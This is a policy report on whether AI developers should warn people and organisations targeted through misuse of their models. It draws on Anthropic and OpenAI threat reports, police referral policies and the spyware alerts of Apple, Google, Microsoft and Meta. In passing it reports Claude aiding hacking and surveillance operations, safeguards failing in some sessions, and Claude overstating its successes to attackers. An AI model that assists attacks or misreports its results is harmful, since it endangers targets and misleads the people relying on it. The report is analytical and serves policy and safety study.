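# Should AI Developers Warn People and Organisations Targeted Through Misuse of Their Models?

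## What does it mean for a developer to warn someone targeted through its model?

Customers of AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use those models over the internet. Their requests pass through computers that the developer operates, so the developer can see at least part of what they do. Occasionally it discovers that a customer is using a model against a particular person or organisation, for example to break into a company or track a dissident. The developer then has to decide whom to tell. One option is to tell the target, meaning the person or organisation that the customer is trying to harm.

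Suppose that an employee of an AI developer opens a session that an automated system has flagged. The user is using the model to copy records in batches from the customer database of a retail company, whose name appears in the logs. The retailer has no account with the developer and has probably noticed nothing. The employee can close the user's account in a minute, but then has to decide who else to tell. The example is invented, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several like it. In one, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters started with a single stolen access token and gained full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

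### How a developer learns that there is a target

Software screens the traffic first because there is too much for staff to read. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the tools: classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a category of content; reasoning models; hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files; and blocklists. Reports from users and outsiders supplement these tools.

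A flag on its own is weak evidence. When Anthropic deployed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, some of the exchanges it flagged were false positives, harmless talk about current events, which became clear only after another system reviewed several of them together. Patterns can also matter more than single messages. When Claude operates a computer, Anthropic uses software to summarise the activity in layers and identify users whose behaviour looks harmful. Staff then examine those users.

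Next, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate to a deeper investigation, which the company reserves for a small number of cases.

Investigators then try to find out how far the activity extends, because a determined user rarely keeps to one account. Anthropic traced 29 accounts to one man's fake-news business in Bangladesh, and noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point on a commercial VPN. Some investigations start with a tip from outside. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender in Kenya, and a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

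The target's name usually appears during the misuse because the model needs it to carry out the task. A hacker, for example, has to tell the model which address to scan. Teams of AI agents keep lists of targets and the passwords stolen from each so that they can resume work the next day. One French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's account was tracking 42 organisations and had breached at least 14 of them. A developer with such records would know which organisations had been breached and which had been targeted but not yet breached, and a warning would mean something different to each group.

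### Where the developer cannot see

Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal obligations and for combating misuse, and it keeps the classifiers' results. Serious misuse can be hard to detect once the text is discarded, because it may be spread across many sessions and accounts that do not look alarming individually. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with its model Claude Fable 5. Banks and other regulated firms found that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise in which the logs sit in the customer's own cloud storage, automated systems search them for signs of misuse, and the alerts go to the customer without an Anthropic employee needing to look.

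OpenAI has designed a similar system, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company's staff receive the category and severity of an alert, but not the content unless the customer chooses to share it. They might learn that someone is attempting a cyberattack but have no way to find out who the target is. The customer would know, but if the customer is the attacker, nobody who might warn the target knows who it is.

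Developers know even less about how people use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models run on the user's own computer, and their makers cannot monitor what people ask them, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains. Some projects begin with a hosted model and move to a local one. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models at the agency's premises. Anthropic could ban the consultant, but it could not stop the platform and cannot see whom the agency looks up on it.

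An intruder who steals a company's access key to an AI service can use it to run attacks that appear to come from the company. The company is then a target too, and it is unusually easy to warn because the developer already has its contact details.

### Five responses that people confuse

Public argument about these cases tends to treat "reporting" as one act. It covers at least five, which differ in who learns what.

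The model can refuse a request, or the developer can close the account, but in either case only the user finds out. The "warnings" OpenAI lists among its enforcement measures are notices to users about their own conduct. A ban takes away a tool, sometimes only briefly. The operator of one reseller platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days. A ban also does nothing about passwords the user has already stolen.

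A developer can make a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority. OpenAI says that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm ...". Officers then decide whether to warn the target, and may choose to visit the user or wait and gather evidence. OpenAI also has ways to notify a parent, and planned in April 2026 to add a trusted contact for adults, but those messages concern the user's own safety.

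A developer can tell other companies. The information they share is mostly technical, such as web domains, network addresses and the names of malicious apps. The recipients use it to block the same attackers on their own services. Some recipients also know more about the targets than the developer does. An app store, for instance, has records of who installed a fraudulent app.

A developer can publish a threat intelligence report, which describes misuse that it found and stopped. These reports come out weeks or months after the events and usually don't name the victims. Anthropic, for example, writes of "an airline" where intruders reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but passengers could not tell from this whether to worry. The reports are still somewhat useful to targets with a security team, because they often list traces of the attackers that an organisation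 can look for in its own logs, but private citizens have no logs to search.

Finally, the developer can warn the target by telling it, directly or through an intermediary, that it is or may be in danger. The warning need not identify the user or quote the conversation. It could simply be "Someone is using this password to read your database." According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company shares its findings with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public, though in the ShinyHunters case it also dealt with victims.

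A developer may do all of these or only one. In the retailer's case, the developer could issue a ban, make a referral and publish a report while the stolen password still worked.

### Five kinds of target

Organisations under attack by hackers are the easiest targets for a developer to identify. The developer can typically see the organisation's domain names, the credentials the intruder holds and often the data being stolen. If warned, the organisation can cancel the credentials, shut out the intruder and alert its own customers. But the number of targets may grow quickly. According to Anthropic, a ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its client organisations. The people whose records those clients kept may be affected too.

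A person under surveillance appears as a name, a social media handle or an entry in a dossier. In the Chinese operations that Anthropic uncovered, users compiled the birth dates, birthplaces and immigration dates of religious figures, and one user produced guidance naming ten private citizens for what the security services call "control". Other targets are harder to identify. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, where the targets would include anyone who turned up. People who learn they are being watched can secure their accounts, change phones, be wary of new contacts or stay away from a venue, though they have fewer options if they live under the government that is watching them.

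With fraud, the victim may be talking to the model. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them during two weeks of April 2026. The developer may be able to read what victims wrote. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, they disclosed serious illness or acute distress. But the developer may still not know who the victims are, because their accounts are with the app. A victim who is warned in time can stop paying and dispute the charges with a bank.

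A user who threatens or stalks someone may refer to them only as "my husband" or "my ex", but that can be enough to identify them. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT crafted a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband. A developer that knows who its user is could presumably find the spouse. But OpenAI points out that users may not discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. Someone who plans to shoot into a crowd may also have no particular victim in mind. A person who is warned can leave home, seek a protective order, or alert the police and an employer or school.

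When a user uploads a photograph to make sexual images of someone without their consent, the developer has no ready way to identify that person unless the user types a name or the picture contains one. If warned, the person could preserve evidence, prepare for blackmail and ask websites to remove copies. For children, the law already requires a report, and OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero retention. In the United States, the report refers the case to a national clearing house, and the family may or may not hear of it.

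### What a duty would turn on

Anyone who proposes a legal or moral duty for developers to warn targets needs to say when it applies. Five conditions recur in these proposals.

1. Knowledge: the developer has good grounds to believe that the danger is real. A raw flag gives less of this than a human reviewer's judgement. One can also ask about what the developer would have known had it looked, since the Californian rule for therapists, which began with the *Tarasoff* case, extends to dangers that they should have recognised.
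2. Identifiability: the developer can name or locate the target with reasonable effort from what it already holds. The victim in *Tarasoff* had a name. In many AI cases, as the law professor Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, observes, no such person exists.
3. Seriousness: the harm is grave enough, and likely and near enough, to justify acting on what a user wrote in private. A plan to kill someone next week and a clumsy attempt at spam lie far apart on this scale.
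4. Ability to reach the target: there is an address, or an intermediary, through which a message would arrive and be believable. A developer may know a dissident's full name and have only an email account that the attacker is already reading.
5. Usefulness: the target can do something with the warning that it would not have done anyway. This depends partly on what the target already knows. Russian spies whom Anthropic tracked turned off read receipts in the WhatsApp accounts they had taken over, so that the owners would not notice. It depends on the detail in the message as well. The hacktivist with 42 organisations on his list had tampered with one victim's backups, and a warning that left this out could have led the victim to restore its systems from them and let him back in.

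## What do AI developers do now when they find a target?

Anthropic has reported contacting victims of two hacking campaigns that used its models. It has not published how many it contacted or how it chose them. In its threat intelligence reports of August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026, it does not mention warning any private citizen whom a user was watching, impersonating or defrauding. OpenAI's stated policy on threats of violence is to tell the police, who then decide whether to warn the person in danger.

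Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it is incomplete. They write threat intelligence reports for other developers, security teams and governments, and could easily leave out a private call to a victim. Someone may have warned the target even if the developer's report doesn't mention it.

### Anthropic's cases in 2025

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the stolen files held patients' records, bank details and social security numbers. The ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and sent technical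 indicators to what it called "key partners". These partners were authorities, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

Anthropic does not mention contacting the 17 organisations. Some already knew, because ransom notes had appeared on their computers, but an earlier warning might have reached them during the theft. People whose details were in the stolen files had no ransom note to alert them. Claude drew up "profit plans" for the criminal, and one option was to extort these people, such as an organisation's major donors.

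The same report covers a Chinese hacker who spent nine months attacking Vietnamese infrastructure and appears to have compromised major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic shared intelligence with "relevant authorities" but did not say in which country. Telling Vietnamese authorities would also have warned one of the victims, the government itself, but if the authorities were American, the Vietnamese government may never have received the information.

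Companies that unknowingly hired North Korean IT workers were victims too. About 80% of the workers' use of Claude looked like the daily work of someone already employed, so employers were probably still paying salaries that help to fund North Korea's weapons programmes. An employer who found out could end the contract and check what the worker could see. Anthropic describes banning the accounts and improving its tools for spotting similar ones, but does not mention telling any employer.

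Anthropic was more explicit about notifying targets in November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and, over the next ten days, "notified affected entities as appropriate" while it was still working out how far the campaign extended. The victims it contacted therefore heard weeks before the public did.

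Anthropic does not explain whether "affected entities" means all 30 targets or only the few that the group had broken into. An organisation that had kept the attackers out might still want to know that a foreign intelligence service was interested in it. Anthropic also gives no example of a case in which notification would be inappropriate.

There was good reason to check before contacting anyone, because Claude often exaggerated its successes to the attackers. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. A developer that passed on every claimed success in the logs would have told some organisations about break-ins that never happened. But delay was also risky, because the group seems to have handed its access to other teams, who could keep using it during the delay.

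### Whom Anthropic told in 2026

Anthropic states at the start of its September 2026 report that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". For some cases it also mentions specific recipients. The table covers twenty operations against people or organisations that Anthropic could apparently identify, at least in part. It excludes propaganda for a general audience, tools still in testing, weapons and biological research, and the copying of Claude by rival laboratories. "General statement only" means that Anthropic mentions no specific recipient for that case.

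| Operation | Targets | Recipients Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and at least two former senior Ukrainian officials | General statement only |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | A technology provider, an airline, an energy company and others | Government authorities, industry partners and victims |
| Espionage by a group in Changsha, China | Roughly 50 organisations, including an education company that lost student data | General statement only |
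| Theft from AI companies | Roughly 30 AI companies | General statement only |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties, media and think tanks | General statement only |
| Pro-Russian radio operation, Central African Republic | Opposition politicians | General statement only |
| Election manipulation, Malaysia | An opposition politician and civil-society groups | General statement only |
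| Russian state media | Moldova's president | Industry and research partners |
| Iranian propaganda offices | International officials and Iranian opposition figures | Industry and research partners |
| Exiled Iranian opposition movement | An activist whom it impersonated, and dozens of people in Iran | General statement only |
| Campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | 18 members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN rapporteurs | Industry partners |
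| Chinese recruitment of informants in Syria | Uyghurs, people with access to them, and exiled journalists | General statement only |
| Chinese religious affairs desk | Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members | General statement only |
| Chinese "stability maintenance" | Ten private citizens, overseas activists and a march in Vancouver | General statement only |
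| Chinese "public opinion monitoring" | Dissidents, minorities, and labour and student activists | General statement only |
| Two Iranian security units | 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, among others | General statement only |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Users of roughly 25 million SIM cards | General statement only |
| Iranian profiling | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | General statement only |
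| Iranian naval reconnaissance | US naval forces, including individual personnel | Government authorities |
| Network of dating apps | At least 25,000 users | Other AI labs, Apple and Google |

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates are the only attackers in the table whose victims Anthropic mentions contacting. It writes that it engaged the victims "to remediate threats posed by the actors", which suggests it gave them practical help as well as notice. It is unclear which victims it contacted. In one case the attackers took data from thousands of organisations, all clients of one software company. Anthropic may have spoken only to that company and relied on it to tell the clients, who would then have had to tell their own customers.

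In one breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a warning would probably have reached the victim after its data was gone. It would still have been useful, because the attackers held stolen data for extortion and resale and set up ways back in that would survive a password change. They also used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. Anthropic could block the key, but its owner was better placed to find out how it had leaked and what else the attackers had taken.

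People whose records are stolen are harder to reach than the organisation that held the records. The French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined stolen data into a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. A warning to a political party would protect those people only if the party passed it on.

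### Dissidents and other individuals

The people in the "stability maintenance" case had more to fear than a data breach. A Chinese police academy student used Claude to write guidance on ten private citizens, with categories for people to stop from petitioning, people to summon for coercive "talks" and people whose movements and messages officers should monitor. A state security bureau scouted the Vancouver march, Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and screenings linked to the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic says it banned the accounts, traced their shared infrastructure and worked on its safeguards, which had failed in some of these sessions. It does not mention warning the ten citizens or the organisers of the march.

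A message to one of the ten might have passed through channels that the Chinese police monitor, and could have made that person's position worse. The organisers in Vancouver were much easier to help, because they were in another country, presumably had public contact details, and could have changed the route or spoken to Canadian police. If Anthropic told the Canadian authorities, which its general statement allows for, the organisers may have heard from them.

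In another case, people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. They then used Claude to hold political conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who as far as Anthropic knows did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people. A candid political message in a stranger's files is a serious risk for an Iranian. With an early warning, the activist could have told his contacts to stop replying, and they would have had reason to believe him. Anthropic reports banning the accounts but does not mention contacting the activist.

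A published report can warn anyone it identifies, though late. Anthropic named the Uyghur Post and the social media account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage from China. One Chinese operation planned to discredit the Uyghur Post's journalists, and another operation was monitoring the account. Both targets could have learned of this from the report in September 2026, though Anthropic had disrupted the surveillance cases between January and July. The report could not warn the ten citizens because Anthropic withheld their names. Publishing the names would have revealed to anyone, including their neighbours and employers, that the police were interested in them.

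The dating-app case is similar but larger in scale. Anthropic gave details of the operation to other AI labs, whose models the studio had also used, and to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps. It also published ten of the apps' brand names, including Romi, Haven and Gracechat, in a long security report. Customers who read the report could recognise an app they had used, but few of the 25,000 are likely to have done so. Apple and Google were much better placed to message each customer. Anthropic does not report whether it asked them to, or whether they did.

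Some people in the report had their information exposed even though nobody was targeting them. The Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, and a third, Xiaomi, replayed its users' sessions through Claude. As a result, Anthropic received the names and contact details of hundreds of Xiaomi's users, as well as working passwords belonging to several Chinese companies. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding. It had enough information to contact at least some of those affected, but does not mention trying to do so.

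Fourteen of the twenty entries in the table name nobody beyond those covered by the general statement. This may be partly caution, since a developer that has privately warned a dissident has good reason not to publicise it. For some targets, a referral may also have been enough. US naval forces, for example, would hear from the American government if that was the government Anthropic told. But Anthropic did report contacting companies hit by hackers, as well as Apple and Google. If it regularly warned individuals, we would expect it to mention doing so, at least without naming them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that such warnings are rare.

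### OpenAI's reports on misuse

OpenAI publishes similar reports. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes scams in which users had ChatGPT write messages that sounded more engaging and more like a native speaker's. One message opened with a friendly line about golf and came from a "pig butchering" network, which wins a victim's trust over time before taking their money. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that other users posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials, and that OpenAI responded by banning the accounts.

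Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. A prime minister has staff and security services to deal with a smear campaign, and could read about this one in the newspapers. The lesser-known people in such status reports have no such staff and can't read about their own cases in the news, so a general account of a campaign to suppress dissent does little to warn them.

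### Threats of violence

OpenAI treats threats of violence separately from hacking and propaganda. Its policy, which it has reworded several times, is to refer serious cases to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

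After the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister about how the company had applied its threshold for telling the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". It later brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing and loosened the criteria, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company found it today.

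By April 2026, OpenAI's policy was to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The new wording dropped "may" and "serious physical", and it referred to a risk, which is easier to establish than a plan. On paper, the company therefore refers more cases than it did in mid-2025, although much still depends on how reviewers understand "imminent". For example, a man who writes for months about hurting his former wife but never mentions a date might or might not be reported.

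None of these versions mentions telling the person in danger. OpenAI comes closest in the April statement, where it writes that in some sensitive cases it "may contact others who are best positioned to help". This could include a target, but the recipients it goes on to discuss are the police, parents and an adult user's trusted contact. Its rule for parents could be adapted for targets. Parents get only the information they need to keep their teenager safe, not access to the teenager's conversations. The former wife in the example could likewise learn that she may be in danger without reading what the man wrote.

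The public debate has also focused on alerting the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting law enforcement, and families make a similar complaint in the lawsuits described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

### How a referral reaches the target

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not disclose how many concerned a particular person, which countries' authorities received them or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria have changed the number of referrals.

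It did offer two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and left on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son, so he must have entered custody around June 20, before the quarter that the figure of 200 covers. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his questions without ChatGPT's answers.

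This is probably the best case for a referral in place of a direct warning. An eight-year-old can do little with a warning, and OpenAI would have had to work out which adult to call without alerting the father. The authorities could detain the father and keep him away from the boy, which a message to the family could not have done. But the information had to pass through an American agency and a Brazilian ministry before it reached people who could act on it, and either could have delayed it or set it aside. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police partly to speed up this process. OpenAI's other example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Targets of cyberstalking are often adults who could take precautions as soon as they were warned.

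The other measures OpenAI announced with the figure, on October 30, 2026, apply to the user. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause might calm the user down, but the user might also move to another service, where OpenAI could no longer see their activity and the target would still be unaware of the threat.

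### Rules and numbers

Targets cannot learn from these documents when to expect a warning. Anthropic uses the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate", which imply that someone there decides, but it doesn't say what the decision depends on. OpenAI is more specific about when it contacts the police than Anthropic is about when it warns victims. OpenAI's threshold is vague, but outsiders can quote it and ask whether the company followed it.

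OpenAI also has a written policy on releasing user data to governments, which requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). The policy does not cover requests from users or private litigants. Someone who suspects that a former partner is using ChatGPT to stalk them therefore cannot use it to find out whether they are right, and would have to persuade the police to make the request.

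Neither OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* nor Anthropic's three reports give a count of warnings to targets. OpenAI's totals for January to June 2026 include 28 emergency requests from governments, 146 other requests for the content of conversations and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. The emergency requests are far fewer than the 200 referrals in the following three months. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to alert the authorities to a danger much more often than they contact it about one.

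OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 and a new edition every six months after that (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The first will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples of violence-related harm. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not listed the figures it will contain. It could include the number of referrals with an identifiable target and how many of those targets were warned. OpenAI would need to hear back from the police to know the second number.

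## How do other technology companies and governments warn people who are targeted?

Since 2012, Google has warned Gmail users when it believes government-backed hackers are targeting them. Apple, Microsoft and Meta later set up similar schemes. All four mostly warn their own customers, whom they can reach through an account, whereas the target of an AI model's misuse is usually a stranger to the developer. Governments run most of the schemes that reach strangers, and they can send an officer to someone's door or ask another country's authorities to do it.

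### Apple's notices about spyware

Apple warns people targeted with mercenary spyware, the phone-hacking software that private firms such as NSO Group sell to governments. According to Apple, attackers use it against very few people, often journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. Apple relies only on its own investigations to find these attacks. When it finds one, it puts an alert on the lock screen and in the settings of the target's iPhone, emails the addresses on the account and shows a banner on the account's web page. Apple added the lock-screen alert in August 2026. It begins "Apple detected a mercenary spyware attack targeted at your iPhone", according to Malwarebytes' *Apple now uses iPhone alerts for targets of mercenary spyware* (2026).

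A fake warning would be an effective way to phish people. Apple's warnings never ask recipients to click a link, install anything or give a password, and recipients can check that a warning is genuine by signing in to their Apple account page. An AI developer can't offer this check to someone who has no account with it.

Apple recommends that people it warns turn on Lockdown Mode, a setting that switches off features attackers often exploit. It also suggests contacting a 24-hour helpline at the nonprofit Access Now. The helpline is for civil society groups and human rights defenders, so other people Apple warns, such as a Ukrainian soldier in August 2026, may have to look for help elsewhere.

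Apple does not tell recipients what prompted the warning, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection. It also does not name a suspect or a country, or say whether the attack worked. Only a forensic examination by someone other than Apple can establish that, and such examinations have confirmed infections in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia, according to Amnesty International's *What are the Apple threat notifications?*.

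Since 2021 Apple has notified users in more than 150 countries. In August 2026 it sent an unusually large round of notifications, to people in 110 countries. A researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) took this as a sign "that something bigger is going on". Another round followed at the end of October, in 99 countries. Smalley's *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that one recipient, Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey, had already received two notifications that year. Apple does not publish the number of people it warns, and it did not give one when reporters asked about a round in December 2025, according to New India Abroad's *Apple, Google send new round of cyber threat notifications to users*.

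### Google and Microsoft

Google needs less evidence than Apple to send a warning. It typically warns a user who has received an email with a harmful attachment or a link to a fake login page, even if it blocked the attempt. *Government-backed attack alerts*, Google's notes for administrators, says that an alert may be a false alarm. Fewer than 0.1% of users ever face a government-backed attack.

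Google deliberately delays its warnings about government-backed attacks and sends them in batches so that attackers cannot work out which of their actions it noticed (Huntley, 2018, *A reminder about government-backed phishing*). Users learn only that someone may have tried to get into their account or computer within roughly the last month. Google won't tell them exactly when the attempt happened or how it was detected, and it never indicates which government it suspects (Google, 2017). It gives advice based on the user's current settings, such as turning on two-step verification or buying a physical security key. The warning reappears after a short time as a reminder (Google, *Government-backed attackers may be trying to steal your password*).

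If the account belongs to an employer or a university, Google also alerts the administrator, who can reset the password. This makes sense for a company, but less sense for an employee who doesn't want their employer to know that a foreign government is interested in them.

In December 2025 Google simultaneously warned the owners of several hundred accounts whom customers of the spyware firm Intellexa had targeted since 2023, in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Google named the firm in its announcement, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025), and explained that Intellexa's customers mostly sent their malicious links through encrypted messaging apps. A company can therefore warn its users about an attack that reached them through another company's service. An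 AI developer that finds a dissident's email address in a user's files could in principle ask the email provider to warn the dissident.

Google's figures are old. In 2018 it was showing thousands of warnings a month. By October 2021, when it published *Countering threats from Iran* (2021), it had sent more than 50,000 that year, nearly 33% more than at the same point in 2020. Google attributed the increase largely to one Russian campaign.

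Microsoft already told customers when an intruder had targeted or broken into their accounts. At the end of 2015, it also began telling them when it believed the intruder worked for a state. Microsoft's *Additional steps to help keep your personal information secure* (2015) explains that such attacks are likely to be more sophisticated and last longer. BetaNews' *Microsoft warns thousands that they are victims of state-sponsored hacking* gives a 2019 figure of nearly 10,000 customers warned in a year, about 84% of them with business accounts.

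Microsoft also runs AccountGuard, a scheme for political campaigns, parties and pro-democracy groups that covers staff's personal accounts as well as their work accounts. A spy who can't get into a campaign's systems may well try the manager's private email. By October 2019 AccountGuard protected 60,000 accounts in 26 countries and had produced more than 800 notices, according to Microsoft's *Recent cyberattacks require us all to be vigilant* (2019). But people have to opt in, and activists who don't expect a foreign state to target them probably won't.

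### WhatsApp and Meta

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, warns people inside the app. In 2019 it messaged about 1,400 users after finding that attackers had used its calling feature to target their phones with spyware from NSO Group, an Israeli firm. In January 2025 it told about 90 people, including journalists, that it believed attackers had targeted them with spyware from Paragon, another Israeli firm. WhatsApp named Paragon publicly and referred the targets to Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines phones for spyware. In August 2025 it notified fewer than 200 more people about an attack on Apple devices.

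Meta's largest round of warnings was closer to the work of an AI developer's investigators. For its *Threat Report on the Surveillance-for-Hire Industry* (2021), Meta examined the fake accounts that seven surveillance operations were running on Facebook and Instagram. It removed about 1,500 accounts, then alerted around 50,000 people in more than 100 countries whom it believed the operators had targeted. Some operators gathered information about people or befriended them under false names without necessarily hacking them, so Meta was warning people about surveillance as well as hacking. This is a precedent for warning the people in the dossiers that Anthropic found, although there is a large difference in that the people Meta alerted had accounts with the company.

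### Victims with no account

In February 2026 Google dealt with a case much more like those an AI developer might face. A hacking group with suspected links to China had broken into 53 organisations in 42 countries, mainly telecoms companies and government bodies, and was controlling the infected computers through Google Sheets. According to Google's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026), malware on each computer checked a spreadsheet for orders and recorded the computer's name, its user's name and its local network address there. The attackers were using Google's product as intended, just as a hacker might use a chatbot, and the victims did not need to be Google's customers.

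Google shut down the attackers' accounts and cloud projects, issued "formal victim notifications" and began helping organisations whose break-ins it had verified. It has not explained how it identified or contacted the victims, or how many were already customers. At least one was a customer whose systems Google's security arm, Mandiant, was monitoring when it found the malware. Still, Google apparently notified organisations across dozens of countries, which suggests that an AI developer with a good security team could do the same.

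Individuals were harder to help. One infected machine held people's names, phone numbers, voter numbers and national identity numbers. Google suspects that the group wanted such data to track persons of interest, though it did not see the data leave the machine. Google does not mention notifying the people whose details were stored there.

A company may struggle to warn a victim even when it knows who the victim is. Robert Joyce, a former cybersecurity chief at America's National Security Agency, belonged to a working group on the problem. Joyce (2025) writes in *Cyber Victim Notification Working Group* that companies often have only one email address for a victim, who may mistake the message for phishing or never open it.

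The group was following up a proposal from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks. According to Knake's *A Roadmap for Improving Cyber Victim Notification* (2025), the board's last report urged cloud companies to work with phone makers on an "amber alert" for serious cases, which the phone's operating system would deliver much like a flood warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support* says the idea has merit but faces significant obstacles.

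If such a system existed, a company could warn someone who had never been its customer, as long as it could identify their phone. Apple already sends a similar lock-screen alert, but only for attacks it has detected itself, so an AI developer cannot simply ask Apple to send one.

### The American intelligence agencies' duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have had a formal duty to warn people under threat since 2015, when the director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 191. It applies when an agency obtains "credible and specific" information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The duty also covers foreigners, businesses and buildings. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them, and if it is unsure whether the threat meets the threshold, it should still give the warning.

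The directive covers much less than the schemes above. If an agency learned that a foreign government was reading a dissident's email, it would have no duty under the directive to warn the dissident unless it also had signs of planned violence.

A senior officer can waive the duty to warn if the victim already knows of the threat, if there is no reasonable way to reach them, or if they are in danger only because they joined an armed conflict. The officer can also waive it if the agency has good reason to think the victim is a terrorist, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal. The broadest ground is that a warning might unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. An AI developer would have a similar but milder concern, because a warning can reveal to the attacker how the developer caught them.

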